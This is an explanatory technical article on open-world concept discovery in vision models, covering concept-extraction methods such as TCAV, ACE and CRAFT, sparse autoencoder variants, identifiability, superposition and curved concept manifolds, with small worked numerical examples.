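# Sparse dictionary learning for open-world concept discovery in vision models

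## What open-world concept discovery means

Open-world concept discovery means extracting recognisable visual patterns from what a vision model computes, without deciding beforehand which patterns to look for or in which class of images. Researchers do this by applying sparse dictionary learning to the vectors of numbers that a model computes internally when it processes a picture. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it may respond to several unrelated visual patterns. The technique therefore looks for a large set of directions, called the dictionary, such that a weighted sum of only a few of them approximates each vector. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a wheel, a texture, or the dorsal fin of a fish.

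An engineer may use open-world concept discovery to find out why a classifier made a mistake, while a scientist may use it to find traits that nobody has formally catalogued. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of an uncatalogued physical trait that separates two subspecies. A method that starts from a list of known traits cannot find it.

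### From heat maps to concepts

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) gave a photograph of the "Man on the Moon" to a ResNet50, a common type of image classifier, which classified it as "shovel". The model had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

The usual tool for investigating such an error is an attribution map: a heat map that marks the pixels or regions that most influenced one output, here the score for "shovel". The earliest kind, known as a saliency map, uses the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, that is, how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Later kinds hide or disturb parts of the picture and record what happens to the score. Either way the result is a set of places. For the moon photograph, a map can mark the astronaut's legs, and the reader still has to guess whether the fabric, the folds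 or the outline mattered there. Fel and colleagues describe this as showing "where" but not "what". (Attribution maps have other weaknesses too, which user studies have brought out.)

Finding the "what" requires looking inside the network. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for an image or a patch of it. A convolutional network such as ResNet50 produces a coarse grid of these vectors, one for each position, and averaging over the grid gives a single vector for the whole image. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. Activations are useful here because, in the late layers of large image classifiers, pieces of image that look alike to a person tend to have vectors that are close together.

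A concept here is a recurring pattern in activations, represented by a direction in activation space, whether or not a person can name it. Many authors require more than that. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) concedes that a precise definition is hard and instead lists three desirable properties: examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, they should resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts, and the concept should matter to the prediction. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) describes concepts as abstractions that generalise from particular instances, ranging from colours, orientations and textures to object parts and whole objects. An advantage of the less demanding definition is that meaning and importance can be tested rather than assumed. An awkward consequence is that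 a direction that recurs across thousands of images counts as a concept even if nobody can make sense of it.

For the moon photograph, CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) returned two influential concepts and their locations. One was dirt, which is common in ImageNet's pictures of shovels. The other was ski trousers, which people tend to wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The astronaut's trousers had produced activations close to those of ski trousers, and the training images had probably never included a spacesuit. This diagnosis is far more specific than a heat map allows, but it also depends on the researchers' interpretation of the image crops.

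The best way to define openness is by what the investigator has to fix before the search begins, because this determines whether a method can find concepts nobody asked about, such as ski trousers. Some methods need a list of concepts and others need a class of images to search for concepts, but a dictionary that learns from unlabelled activations needs neither.

### A fixed list of concepts

Kowal and colleagues use the term "closed-world" for methods in which a labelled dataset defines the concepts of interest. One of their examples is Network Dissection, which analyses a trained network against such a dataset. If the network responds to a pattern that has no label in the dataset, the method cannot report it.

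Their other example is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. Here the investigator writes the list. Suppose she suspects that snow contributes to the answer "shovel". She collects pictures of snow and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network up to some chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the snow side, is the concept activation vector $v$. Next she takes a set $X$ of shovel images and works out, for each image $x$ with activation $a_x$, whether a small step along $v$ would raise the shovel score $s$:

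$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X : \nabla s(a_x)\cdot v > 0\}\right|}{|X|}$$

The score is the fraction of shovel images for which the step helps. It works with only 10 to 20 images per concept, so any one concept takes little labour.

It is hard to choose which concepts to test. Someone puzzled by the moon photograph would probably collect pictures of lunar soil, spacesuits and perhaps flags, but would be unlikely to think of ski trousers. Ghorbani and colleagues argue more generally that the space of candidate concepts may be unlimited and that people may fail to pick the right ones. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) adds that using a list drawn up in advance means assuming the network encodes the concepts on it, which no one can know before examining the network.

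### A fixed class, with its concepts left free

Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) to remove the need for a hand-made list of concepts. It takes a trained classifier and a set of images from one class. They tested it with the Inception-V3 classifier on 100 ImageNet classes and found that 50 images per class were enough. The procedure has four steps.

1. Cut every image into segments, meaning connected regions of similar pixels, with a fast standard algorithm. Do this three times, at 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, so that the coarse cuts can catch whole objects and the fine ones textures. Fifty images yield roughly 7,000 segments.
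2. Resize each segment to the classifier's normal input size, ignoring its proportions, and pass it through the network. Record the activation at a late layer.
3. Group the activations with K-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres so that each vector lies near one of them. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and its centre serves as the concept's vector. Remove the segments that lie far from their centre, and drop clusters that come from a single image.
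4. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, with its segments in the role that the hand-collected pictures used to play, and rank the clusters by it.

In the class "police van", for example, asphalt appears in almost every picture, so its segments form a tidy cluster and survive the third step, while grass that appears in only one picture is discarded. The ranking then rates the van's tyres and the police logo as important, but not the asphalt. For "basketball", the top concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 basketball pictures from the training set and found a jersey in 48 of them. The importance of jerseys counts as a discovery about the classifier because no one had listed them as a concept beforehand.

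ACE still depends on choices made in advance. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which describes an interactive tool built on ACE and TCAV, keeps the 50 images and three resolutions but takes activations from a different layer and uses ten clusters per class by default. Such settings affect the outcome, because earlier layers are better at grouping textures and colours and later ones are better at grouping objects. The segments also introduce distortion, because they do not fill the rectangular input and ACE pads the rest with a constant value, which gives the network images unlike any in its training data. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues also object that K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, even when the segment contains two things.

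Two later methods replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation, which can describe one activation as a mixture of several concepts. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations), by Zhang and colleagues, factorises the grid of activations before averaging over positions and still uses TCAV to rank the concepts. According to Fel and colleagues, this ties concepts to positions, so grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top become different concepts.

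CRAFT averages over positions first. It begins with the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true label, because the aim is to explain the network and not the people who labelled the data. Correctly classified images alone could conceal its biases. By this rule the moon photograph counts as a shovel image. CRAFT then takes rectangular crops of these images and enlarges them to the input size. Modern classifiers often train on crops anyway, so this avoids ACE's padding. The activations of $n$ crops, each a vector of $p$ numbers, form a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

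$$\mathbf{A} \approx \mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{U} \ge 0,\quad \mathbf{W} \ge 0$$

Each of the $r$ columns of $\mathbf{W}$ is the vector of one concept, and each row of $\mathbf{U}$ gives the amounts of the $r$ concepts in one crop. $r$ is much smaller than $n$ or $p$. The algorithm chooses both matrices to minimize the squared error of the approximation. It requires non-negative activations, which many networks produce because their layers set negative values to zero. Since no concept can be subtracted, a crop's activation is approximately a sum of concept vectors, such as those for dirt and trousers, each multiplied by its amount.

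To interpret a column of $\mathbf{W}$, one looks at the crops with the largest amounts of it. For the class "chain saw", these crops seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. For a new image, CRAFT holds $\mathbf{W}$ fixed and solves only for the amounts, so the concepts stay the same across images.

Sometimes the top crops for a concept make no sense together. One reason is that a classifier's last layers pull images of the same class together, which blends concepts that were separate in earlier layers. To deal with this, CRAFT's recursive step takes the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of the unclear concept, goes back to an earlier layer and factorises again, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. CRAFT also measures each concept's importance using a method from sensitivity analysis, and can trace each concept back to pixels to draw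 a separate heat map for it.

Papers differ in the terms they use to describe ACE. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, call it an unsupervised method. Beattie and colleagues group it with TCAV as a method that requires "exemplar sets" and therefore tests ideas that the investigator has defined. Both descriptions have a basis in how ACE works. It is unsupervised in that nobody labels a segment "jersey" or "tyre", but somebody has to supply exemplars of a class, such as 50 pictures of basketball. Ghorbani and colleagues mentioned both aspects in one sentence when they introduced ACE, writing that it explains "an entire class" and does so "without the need for human supervision".

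However, Beattie and colleagues overstate the investigator's role in ACE. She defines only the class, so she did not supply the jersey concept. Elsewhere in the same paper, they list ACE with CRAFT among methods that extract concepts, which is a better description. ACE, ICE and CRAFT do work through a classifier one class at a time, and Fel and colleagues confirm in the 2023 paper that the whole procedure repeats for every class. A pattern spread thinly over hundreds of classes is therefore unlikely to stand out in any one of them.

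### No list and no class

Beattie and colleagues also drop the class. Their model is DINOv3, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses) that learned from images without class labels. They pass ImageNet photographs through it, each divided into 256 patches, and collect the activations of 100 million patches. On these they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a code with few non-zero entries. The code has 16,384 entries, each paired with one direction in the dictionary. The researchers use labels only after training, to check whether any of the entries matches a known category.

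Whether concept discovery is open-world depends more on the data than on the algorithm. ACE uses K-means to cluster segments from one class. Beattie and colleagues also run K-means, as a baseline with 16,384 clusters, on the same unlabelled patches as the autoencoder, and neither method needs a class there. CRAFT's factorisation doesn't require a single class either; Fel and colleagues mention the entire dataset as a possible input before they use one class for their examples. The 2023 paper shows that K-means, NMF and sparse autoencoders all solve the same equation under different constraints. Since all of these methods can run without labels, the case for sparse autoencoders over the older methods has to rest on the quality of the dictionaries they produce.

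*Discover-then-Name* (2024) is another example, using a different model, CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. It trains sparse autoencoders on CLIP's output for a general image collection named CC3M. The dictionary is complete before the paper builds classifiers on top of it for four separate datasets. Because CLIP's output is a single vector per image, each concept describes the whole image and has no location within it.

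A drawback of open-world discovery is that many of the concepts it finds may be irrelevant to a given question. For the moon photograph, CRAFT gave a short list of concepts that all bore on the answer "shovel", because the class had narrowed the search. A dictionary of 16,384 directions from unlabelled patches might contain one for padded trousers, or several, or none, and it would contain thousands that have nothing to do with shovels. It also doesn't indicate which directions influenced the ResNet50, which is a different network in any case. Someone has to choose a question afterwards and look for the entries relevant to it. For butterflies, Beattie and colleagues rank the entries by how well they separate two subspecies. The species labels are needed only for this ranking, after the dictionary has been built, and the same dictionary could be reused for a different question.

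"Open" means that the method is given no list of concepts or classes, but it still depends on prior choices. The investigator picks the images, the layer, the number of directions and how sparse the code should be. People gathered ImageNet's pictures for a list of 1,000 classes, and an autoencoder trained on them learns from that selection even if it never receives the labels.

### Naming as a separate step

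These procedures don't name the directions they find. People chose the words "dirt" and "ski trousers" after looking at crops. Naming can also be automatic, for example by comparing each direction with the representations of many words in a model such as CLIP, but this can reintroduce a fixed vocabulary. If the word list contains "trousers" but no specific kinds of trousers, the output will be "trousers" even if the dictionary has isolated ski trousers, and that label explains nothing about shovels. The problem is worse for patterns that the language has no word for.

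Schrodi and colleagues count the text features of a vision-language model as a predefined set of concepts, just like human annotations, whenever a method builds its explanation out of them. Their own method extracts the directions first and selects among them later. Starting with words would let the vocabulary determine what the search can find. When the words are added afterwards, a poor vocabulary harms only the description of a direction, and someone can return to the direction's top images and describe it better.

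A method can combine the two. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026), a paper on object detection, uses a language model to propose concepts that known object categories share, then adds free vectors that start from random values and are learned during training. The stated reason is that the proposed list is bound to be incomplete.

### Other meanings of "open world"

The field has not settled on the phrase "open-world concept discovery". Kowal and colleagues use it in their title, and by "open-world" they mean that no predefined set of concepts is needed. They apply the word to ACE, ICE, CRAFT and their own method, which links concepts across the layers of a network. Their main example is built from pictures of tow trucks, so their sense of the word allows a fixed class. The stricter sense, in which neither concepts nor classes are fixed, is closer to what Beattie and colleagues call "open-ended feature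 discovery". Beattie and colleagues also cite work that recommends sparse autoencoders for finding "unknown concepts". Schrodi and colleagues use the term unsupervised concept discovery, and the 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues uses automatic concept extraction. A reader who searches for only one of these terms will miss much of the literature.

Elsewhere in computer vision, "open world" has an older, different meaning that concerns the classes a system can recognise. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020), from the laboratory that first formally defined the term, describes a learner that starts with a set of known classes and receives a stream of images. It must assign each image to a known class or declare it unknown, collect the unknowns until there are enough to learn from, sort them into new classes,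 and learn those without forgetting the old ones. In the original version a person labels the new classes, but the 2020 paper tries to do without those labels. *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes open-world learning from open-set learning, which stops once the system has rejected the unknown image, and from open-vocabulary learning, which uses text, such as captions, to recognise classes that have no labelled training images.

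Given the moon photograph, an open-world recogniser should label the astronaut unknown instead of answering "shovel", and after enough similar pictures it should acquire a new class. Concept discovery leaves the ResNet50 and its wrong answer unchanged and tries to list the patterns behind that answer. Each pattern is a direction in activation space, which may correspond to a texture or half an object as easily as to a class. These patterns are also harder to score than a recogniser's answers, which can be checked against the labels of held-out classes, because a pattern that no one has described has no label. Beattie and colleagues therefore test their dictionaries on known categories whose labels they kept out of the training.

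## How a sparse dictionary of concepts is learned

ACE's clusters, CRAFT's factors and the autoencoder that Beattie and colleagues trained on DINOv3 are all solutions to one minimisation problem. Stack $n$ activations of $p$ numbers each as the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{A}$. The task is to find a dictionary $\mathbf{D}$, whose $c$ rows are the atoms, and a matrix $\mathbf{Z}$, whose rows are the codes, so that their product comes as close as possible to $\mathbf{A}$:

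$$(\mathbf{Z}^{*}, \mathbf{D}^{*}) = \underset{\mathbf{Z},\,\mathbf{D}}{\arg\min}\; \|\mathbf{A} - \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{D}\|_F^2$$

The norm sums the squared errors over all entries. In CRAFT's notation, $\mathbf{Z}$ is $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{D}$ is $\mathbf{W}^{\top}$. The equation alone does not determine $\mathbf{Z}$ and $\mathbf{D}$ uniquely, because multiplying $\mathbf{Z}$ by any invertible matrix and $\mathbf{D}$ by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. Each method therefore adds its own constraint, as Fel and colleagues described in 2023.

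### What each constraint allows

| Method | Constraint | How it describes one activation |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | each code is a single 1 and otherwise zeros | as one atom |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the atoms are perpendicular and have length one | as a mixture of atoms with positive or negative weights |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | no negative numbers in $\mathbf{Z}$ or $\mathbf{D}$ | as a sum of parts |
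| Sparse autoencoder | a neural network computes the code, which has at most $K$ non-zero entries | as a sum of a few atoms out of many |

To illustrate the differences, suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three atoms of length one: $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$. With the moon photograph in mind, we can call them "fabric", "snow" and "ski trousers". These labels are invented, though a direction for ski trousers might well lie between the other two. The activation to rebuild is $a=(1.6,0.8)$.

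K-means with its centres at these atoms must replace the activation with a single atom. The fabric and ski trousers atoms are equally close, and choosing either leaves a squared error of 1.0. But the rebuilt activation always lies close to real ones, because K-means puts its centres where activations are dense.

PCA allows mixtures, and no other linear method achieves a smaller squared error with the same number of atoms. But its atoms must be perpendicular, so two dimensions can hold only two. If those are fabric and snow, PCA rebuilds the activation exactly as 1.6 of fabric plus 0.8 of snow, but ski trousers cannot have an atom. Fel and colleagues point out that because PCA looks for the directions along which the data vary most, it may miss a pattern that every example shares, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs. PCA's weights can also be negative, so its reconstructions can contain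 negative entries that the layer could never have produced.

NMF permits overlapping atoms, so all three can be in the dictionary together. It also permits many codes for the same activation. For any number $t$ between 0 and 1, the code $(1.6-0.6t,\;0.8-0.8t,\;t)$ has no negative entries and rebuilds the activation exactly. Most of these codes use all three atoms. NMF codes tend to contain many zeros in practice, but the non-negativity constraint doesn't determine how many. NMF also requires non-negative activations, so it can't be applied to the raw outputs of most vision transformers.

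A sparse autoencoder limits L0, the number of non-zero entries. With a limit of two, only the ends of that range meet it: $(1,0,1)$, which is one unit of fabric and one of ski trousers, and $(1.6,0.8,0)$, which is fabric and snow. Both have zero error and an L0 of 2, but their L1 norms, the sums of the absolute values of their entries, are 2.0 and 2.4 respectively. A method that penalises L1 will therefore choose fabric and ski trousers, while one that only counts non-zero entries will rank the two codes equally.

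*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) extends the list of constraints to include that of archetypal SAEs, which force every atom to be a weighted average of real activations.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat a$:

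$$z = \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(a-b)\right), \qquad \hat a = \mathbf{D}^{\top}z + b$$

The vector $b$ shifts the origin to the middle of the data. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one latent and gives that latent a score for the activation. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving entry by its atom and adds up the results. Training minimises

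$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \|a-\hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

where $S$ measures how far the code is from sparse and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The researcher draws a batch of activations, computes the loss, moves $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$, $\mathbf{D}$ and $b$ a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Most implementations rescale every atom to length one as they go. Otherwise an autoencoder could evade an L1 penalty by making its atoms longer and its codes smaller.

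In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) train on image patches but note that most vision SAEs have used one vector per image.

SAEs differ from older dictionary learning methods in their encoder. Classical algorithms alternate between searching for the best sparse code for every activation and updating the dictionary. The search is hard because the number of possible sets of atoms grows very rapidly with the size of the dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) say in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that these algorithms do not scale to the millions or billions of activations that large models require. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a simple non-linear step.

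That shortcut can cause errors, as the example shows. Suppose the encoder scores each latent by the inner product of its atom with the activation (and $b$ is zero). The scores are 1.6, 0.8 and 1.6. Keeping the best two gives a code of $(1.6,0,1.6)$ and a rebuilt activation of $(2.56,1.28)$, which is 60% too large because fabric and ski trousers overlap and the encoder counts the overlap twice. Training can correct this by changing the encoder weights to $(1,-0.75)$ for fabric and $(0,1.25)$ for ski trousers, so that both latents score exactly 1.0. But the same weights give ski trousers a score of 1.25 on a patch of pure snow. For this kind of reason, Nelson and colleagues doubt that a nearly linear encoder can learn the solutions that sparse-coding theory describes.

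### Choosing which latents stay active

SAE variants differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$, and most are meant to fix a defect in an earlier one. The original design uses a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and an L1 penalty. In the example, the penalty separates the two exact codes, but it also makes both of them too small. With $\lambda=0.32$, the code $(0.9,0,0.9)$ has the lowest possible loss, 0.608, compared with 0.64 for the exact code $(1,0,1)$, but it rebuilds only nine tenths of the activation. Because of this effect, usually called shrinkage, the entries of the code underestimate how much of each atom is present.

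TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the $K$ largest entries at full size. This removes the shrinkage and lets the researcher set L0 directly, but the penalty was also the only thing that distinguished the two exact codes. Another weakness is that every activation gets the same $K$, whether the patch shows an empty sky or a crowded market stall. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a busy patch can use more latents and a plain one fewer, as long as the average is $K$.

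JumpReLU SAEs also let the number of active latents vary between inputs, but they do this by learning a threshold for each latent. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. The training loss penalizes L0, the number of active latents, regardless of how large their values are, so the penalty doesn't shrink those values. Because L0 changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, and training uses an approximate one.

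*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that these choices decide which concepts an SAE can find. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK makes the latents compete, so the regions where they are active are more flexible and can separate concepts that differ in angle. Its fixed $K$ suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions, but some concepts plausibly need more than others. In experiments ranging from synthetic data to real activations, SAEs missed the concepts that did not fit their assumptions. A concept's absence from one SAE's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

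All of these variants allow only positive entries. Nelson and colleagues cite a finding that, as a result, trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, which wastes up to half the dictionary. They use a version of TopK that keeps the $K$ entries with the largest absolute values, positive or negative.

### Splitting and absorption

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) defines three failures that changing the threshold cannot fix. In feature splitting, one concept is split across several latents. In the paper's example, one latent may respond to the stripes of a bird's "striped belly" and another to the belly region, so neither matches the concept well. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to respond to some instances of its concept, and specialised latents respond to them instead.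 In feature composition, two concepts that tend to occur together merge into one latent.

Absorption lowers the loss by making the code sparser. Suppose one atom, $(1,0)$, stands for "dog" and another, $(0,1)$, for the spots of a Dalmatian, and a patch contains one unit of each. The code $(1,1)$ has an L0 of 2 and an L1 norm of 2. If the second atom is instead $(0.71,0.71)$, halfway between the two original directions, a single entry of 1.41 on that atom rebuilds the same activation, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 norm of 1.41. In this sparser solution, the dog latent is active on every dog except Dalmatians. Somebody who looked only at the images that activate it most would see dogs and would have no way to notice that Dalmatians were missing.

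Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries together to keep narrow latents from taking over examples that a broad latent should also cover. For example, the first 500 latents, the first 2,000 and the full set might each have to reconstruct the activation on their own. A small inner dictionary has too few latents to give every breed its own, so its dog latent has to be active on Dalmatians too, and the later latents add the missing detail. The researcher has to choose the size of each level, and there is no natural rule for where "broad" ends.

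Matching pursuit SAEs, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, change the encoder instead. The encoder picks the atom with the highest score, subtracts that atom's contribution, scores the remainder and picks again. Each choice takes account of the ones before it, so the code no longer counts the same content twice when atoms overlap. Because the procedure is greedy, the first choice can affect the result. In the example, fabric and ski trousers tie for first place. If the encoder takes fabric, the remainder is $(0,0.8)$, so it takes snow next and reaches the exact code $(1.6,0.8,0)$, which an L1 penalty would reject. If it takes ski trousers and then fabric, it stops after two steps with a squared error of 0.23. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, add that the greedy subtraction encourages a new form of composition.

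### Several codes for one activation

The two exact codes in the example would explain the same patch differently, since one lists ski trousers and the other lists snow. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, which means that more than one solution fits the observations equally well.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates a classical condition under which a code with $m$ non-zero entries is unique: the dictionary's spark must be greater than $2m$. The spark is the size of the smallest set of atoms in which some atom is a linear combination of the others. In the example, any two atoms are independent, but all three are not, since $d_3 = 0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$. The spark is therefore 3, so the condition guarantees uniqueness for codes with one non-zero entry but not for codes with two.

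Real dictionaries have hundreds of dimensions and could in principle do much better. Checking this is impractical because there are too many sets of atoms to test, and approximate reconstruction adds to the problem by also allowing codes that are only nearly equivalent. Nelson and colleagues prove that there is a dictionary for which, given any continuous sparse encoder, another encoder is equally accurate but activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. Their theorem does not show that trained SAEs learn such dictionaries, but it does establish that two training runs could learn the same atoms and still identify different ones in the same image.

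They also give conditions under which codes are nearly unique. The central one asks that the length of a rebuilt vector stay close to the length of its code:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|\mathbf{D}^{\top}z\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for some small $\delta$. Compressed sensing, the field that studies how to recover sparse signals, calls this the restricted isometry property and demands it for every sparse $z$. Nelson and colleagues demand it only for combinations of latents that occur in the data, which a researcher can measure. The example fails badly. Subtracting one exact code from the other gives $(-0.6,-0.8,1)$, whose squared length is 2, while the vector it rebuilds has length zero.

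So far the dictionary has been fixed, but learning it allows the atoms to change too. A single atom pointing along $(1.6,0.8)$ would rebuild this activation with one entry and an L1 norm of about 1.79, lower than that of either earlier code. If fabric and ski trousers always appeared together in the same proportion, that merged atom would be the best one to learn, and no method could separate the two concepts. Separating them requires activations in which they appear apart or in varying proportions.

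### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a direction, and a network's activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the few concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If both hold, they explain why single entries of an activation are hard to interpret, and an overcomplete dictionary is the right tool for separating the concepts.

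Superposition is plausible because many directions can be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. In the example, three atoms share a plane, and the cosines between $d_3$ and its neighbours are 0.6 and 0.8. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. A network can therefore store thousands of directions with little interference, as long as it uses few of them at once.

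Authors disagree about what "linear" means. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes two readings. The first is that every concept occupies a single direction. The second requires only that representations add up and scale, so a concept could occupy several dimensions. Chiaburu and colleagues use a stronger version, in which every direction also matches something people can understand.

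The hypothesis translates into three conditions on a dictionary: it has far more atoms than dimensions, the atoms are nearly perpendicular, and codes have few non-zero entries. SAE training pushes towards these conditions, but Chiaburu and colleagues say they are at most necessary, not sufficient. A dictionary could meet all three without containing any atom a person could name, because the loss doesn't measure whether people can name the atoms. The hypothesis also doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the network's own directions, or that the network relies on the directions the SAE finds.

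The sparsity assumption may also fail for part of the activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a feature active on most inputs incurs the sparsity penalty each time. Leaving it out of the dictionary can therefore give a lower total loss, despite the added reconstruction error. In vision, overall brightness and position in the frame might be such features.

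The most ambitious defence of single directions comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ atoms from a well-behaved set, where "well-behaved" is a condition close to restricted isometry, and that the data contain every combination of $K$ atoms in varied amounts. They then prove that the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ atoms at a time, and one with a smaller total number of atoms must use at least $2K$ on some inputs. (The three atoms of the worked example don't qualify as well-behaved, so there is no contradiction.)

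They also prove that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms should recover the most common ones first. It follows that a broad concept that splits as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the concept and its parts. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in the SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, and some broad concepts disappeared and later returned.

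These results are evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only produce finer fragments. However, they come from text, and there is better evidence that topics are discrete than that shades of light are, for example. The theorem also assumes that atoms are single directions, which critics of the linear view dispute.

### Concepts that curve

A short curved line can have any orientation from 0° to 360°. An atom can represent one orientation, and its entry in the code can measure how strongly the line is present, but increasing the entry doesn't represent a rotation of the line. As the line turns, its activation moves along a closed loop, which doesn't fit in a single direction. This loop is an example of a manifold, a smooth, low-dimensional curve or surface.

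Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, replace the sum of scaled directions with a sum of points on manifolds:

$$a = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

where $S$ is the small set of concepts present and $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of concept $i$. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis again. Otherwise an SAE can represent a manifold in three ways. It captures the manifold if one small, fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on it. It shatters the manifold if nearly separate sets of latents cover different stretches, like tiles. Dilution lies in between: many overlapping latents share the work, and no small group is enough.

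Reconstruction can be excellent in all three cases, so the training loss cannot be used to tell them apart. In a synthetic test with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, Bhalla and colleagues found that a TopK SAE with 512 latents captured manifolds best with $K$ near 4, shattered them at smaller values and diluted them at larger ones. They then trained five kinds of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and looked at concepts such as years, colours and days of the week. None of the SAEs captured the manifolds compactly. Individual latents covered stretches of a manifold, and rebuilding the whole manifold took many more latents than the manifold has dimensions.

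Fragmentation of this kind would explain why two training runs can produce different latents, since several ways of tiling a loop may be equally good. Someone who inspects one latent alone will see only a slice of a concept and may invent a meaning for it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raises a concern that matters more for discovery. Because each extra tile can lower the loss slightly, an SAE may use its latents on common manifolds and leave too few for rare features, such as an uncatalogued trait of a butterfly.

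The main evidence in vision comes from *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). Its block-sparse featurizers divide the dictionary into small blocks of atoms and limit how many blocks, rather than atoms, can be active. The length of a block's code measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction indicates which version of the concept it is. Earlier researchers had found neurons and SAE latents in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. A single block covered all of these orientations as one loop.

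On DINOv3, the team compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Some of those bits identify the active atoms, and grouping atoms into blocks reduces their number. Choosing 2 of 100 blocks takes about 12 bits, whereas choosing any 6 of 300 separate atoms takes about 40. Larger blocks need more numbers inside each block, however, and blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest descriptions. When the team allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the blocks used about three on average. Ordinary SAEs needed more bits at every dictionary size and sparsity tested.

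Some papers defend the view that concepts are represented as single directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that a circle of months can arise when a network compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features, in which case the circle would be a by-product of storage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares this result with experiments on two language models, where replacing only the circular part of an activation reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. These experiments show that the circle contains what later layers use, but they don't distinguish twelve compressed features from a genuinely circular one, and the review leaves that question open. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes the more modest point that even if the days of the week form a loop, a linear boundary can still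 separate Monday from the other days.

That point works well for days of the week, of which there are seven, but less well for orientation or lighting. These have no natural units, so the number of atoms depends on the size of the dictionary and not on the concept. The reduction in bits does not prove that DINOv3's concepts are curved, because a few straight features that are usually active together would also take fewer bits to describe as a block. The vision evidence supports grouping atoms more strongly than it supports any particular shape within a group.

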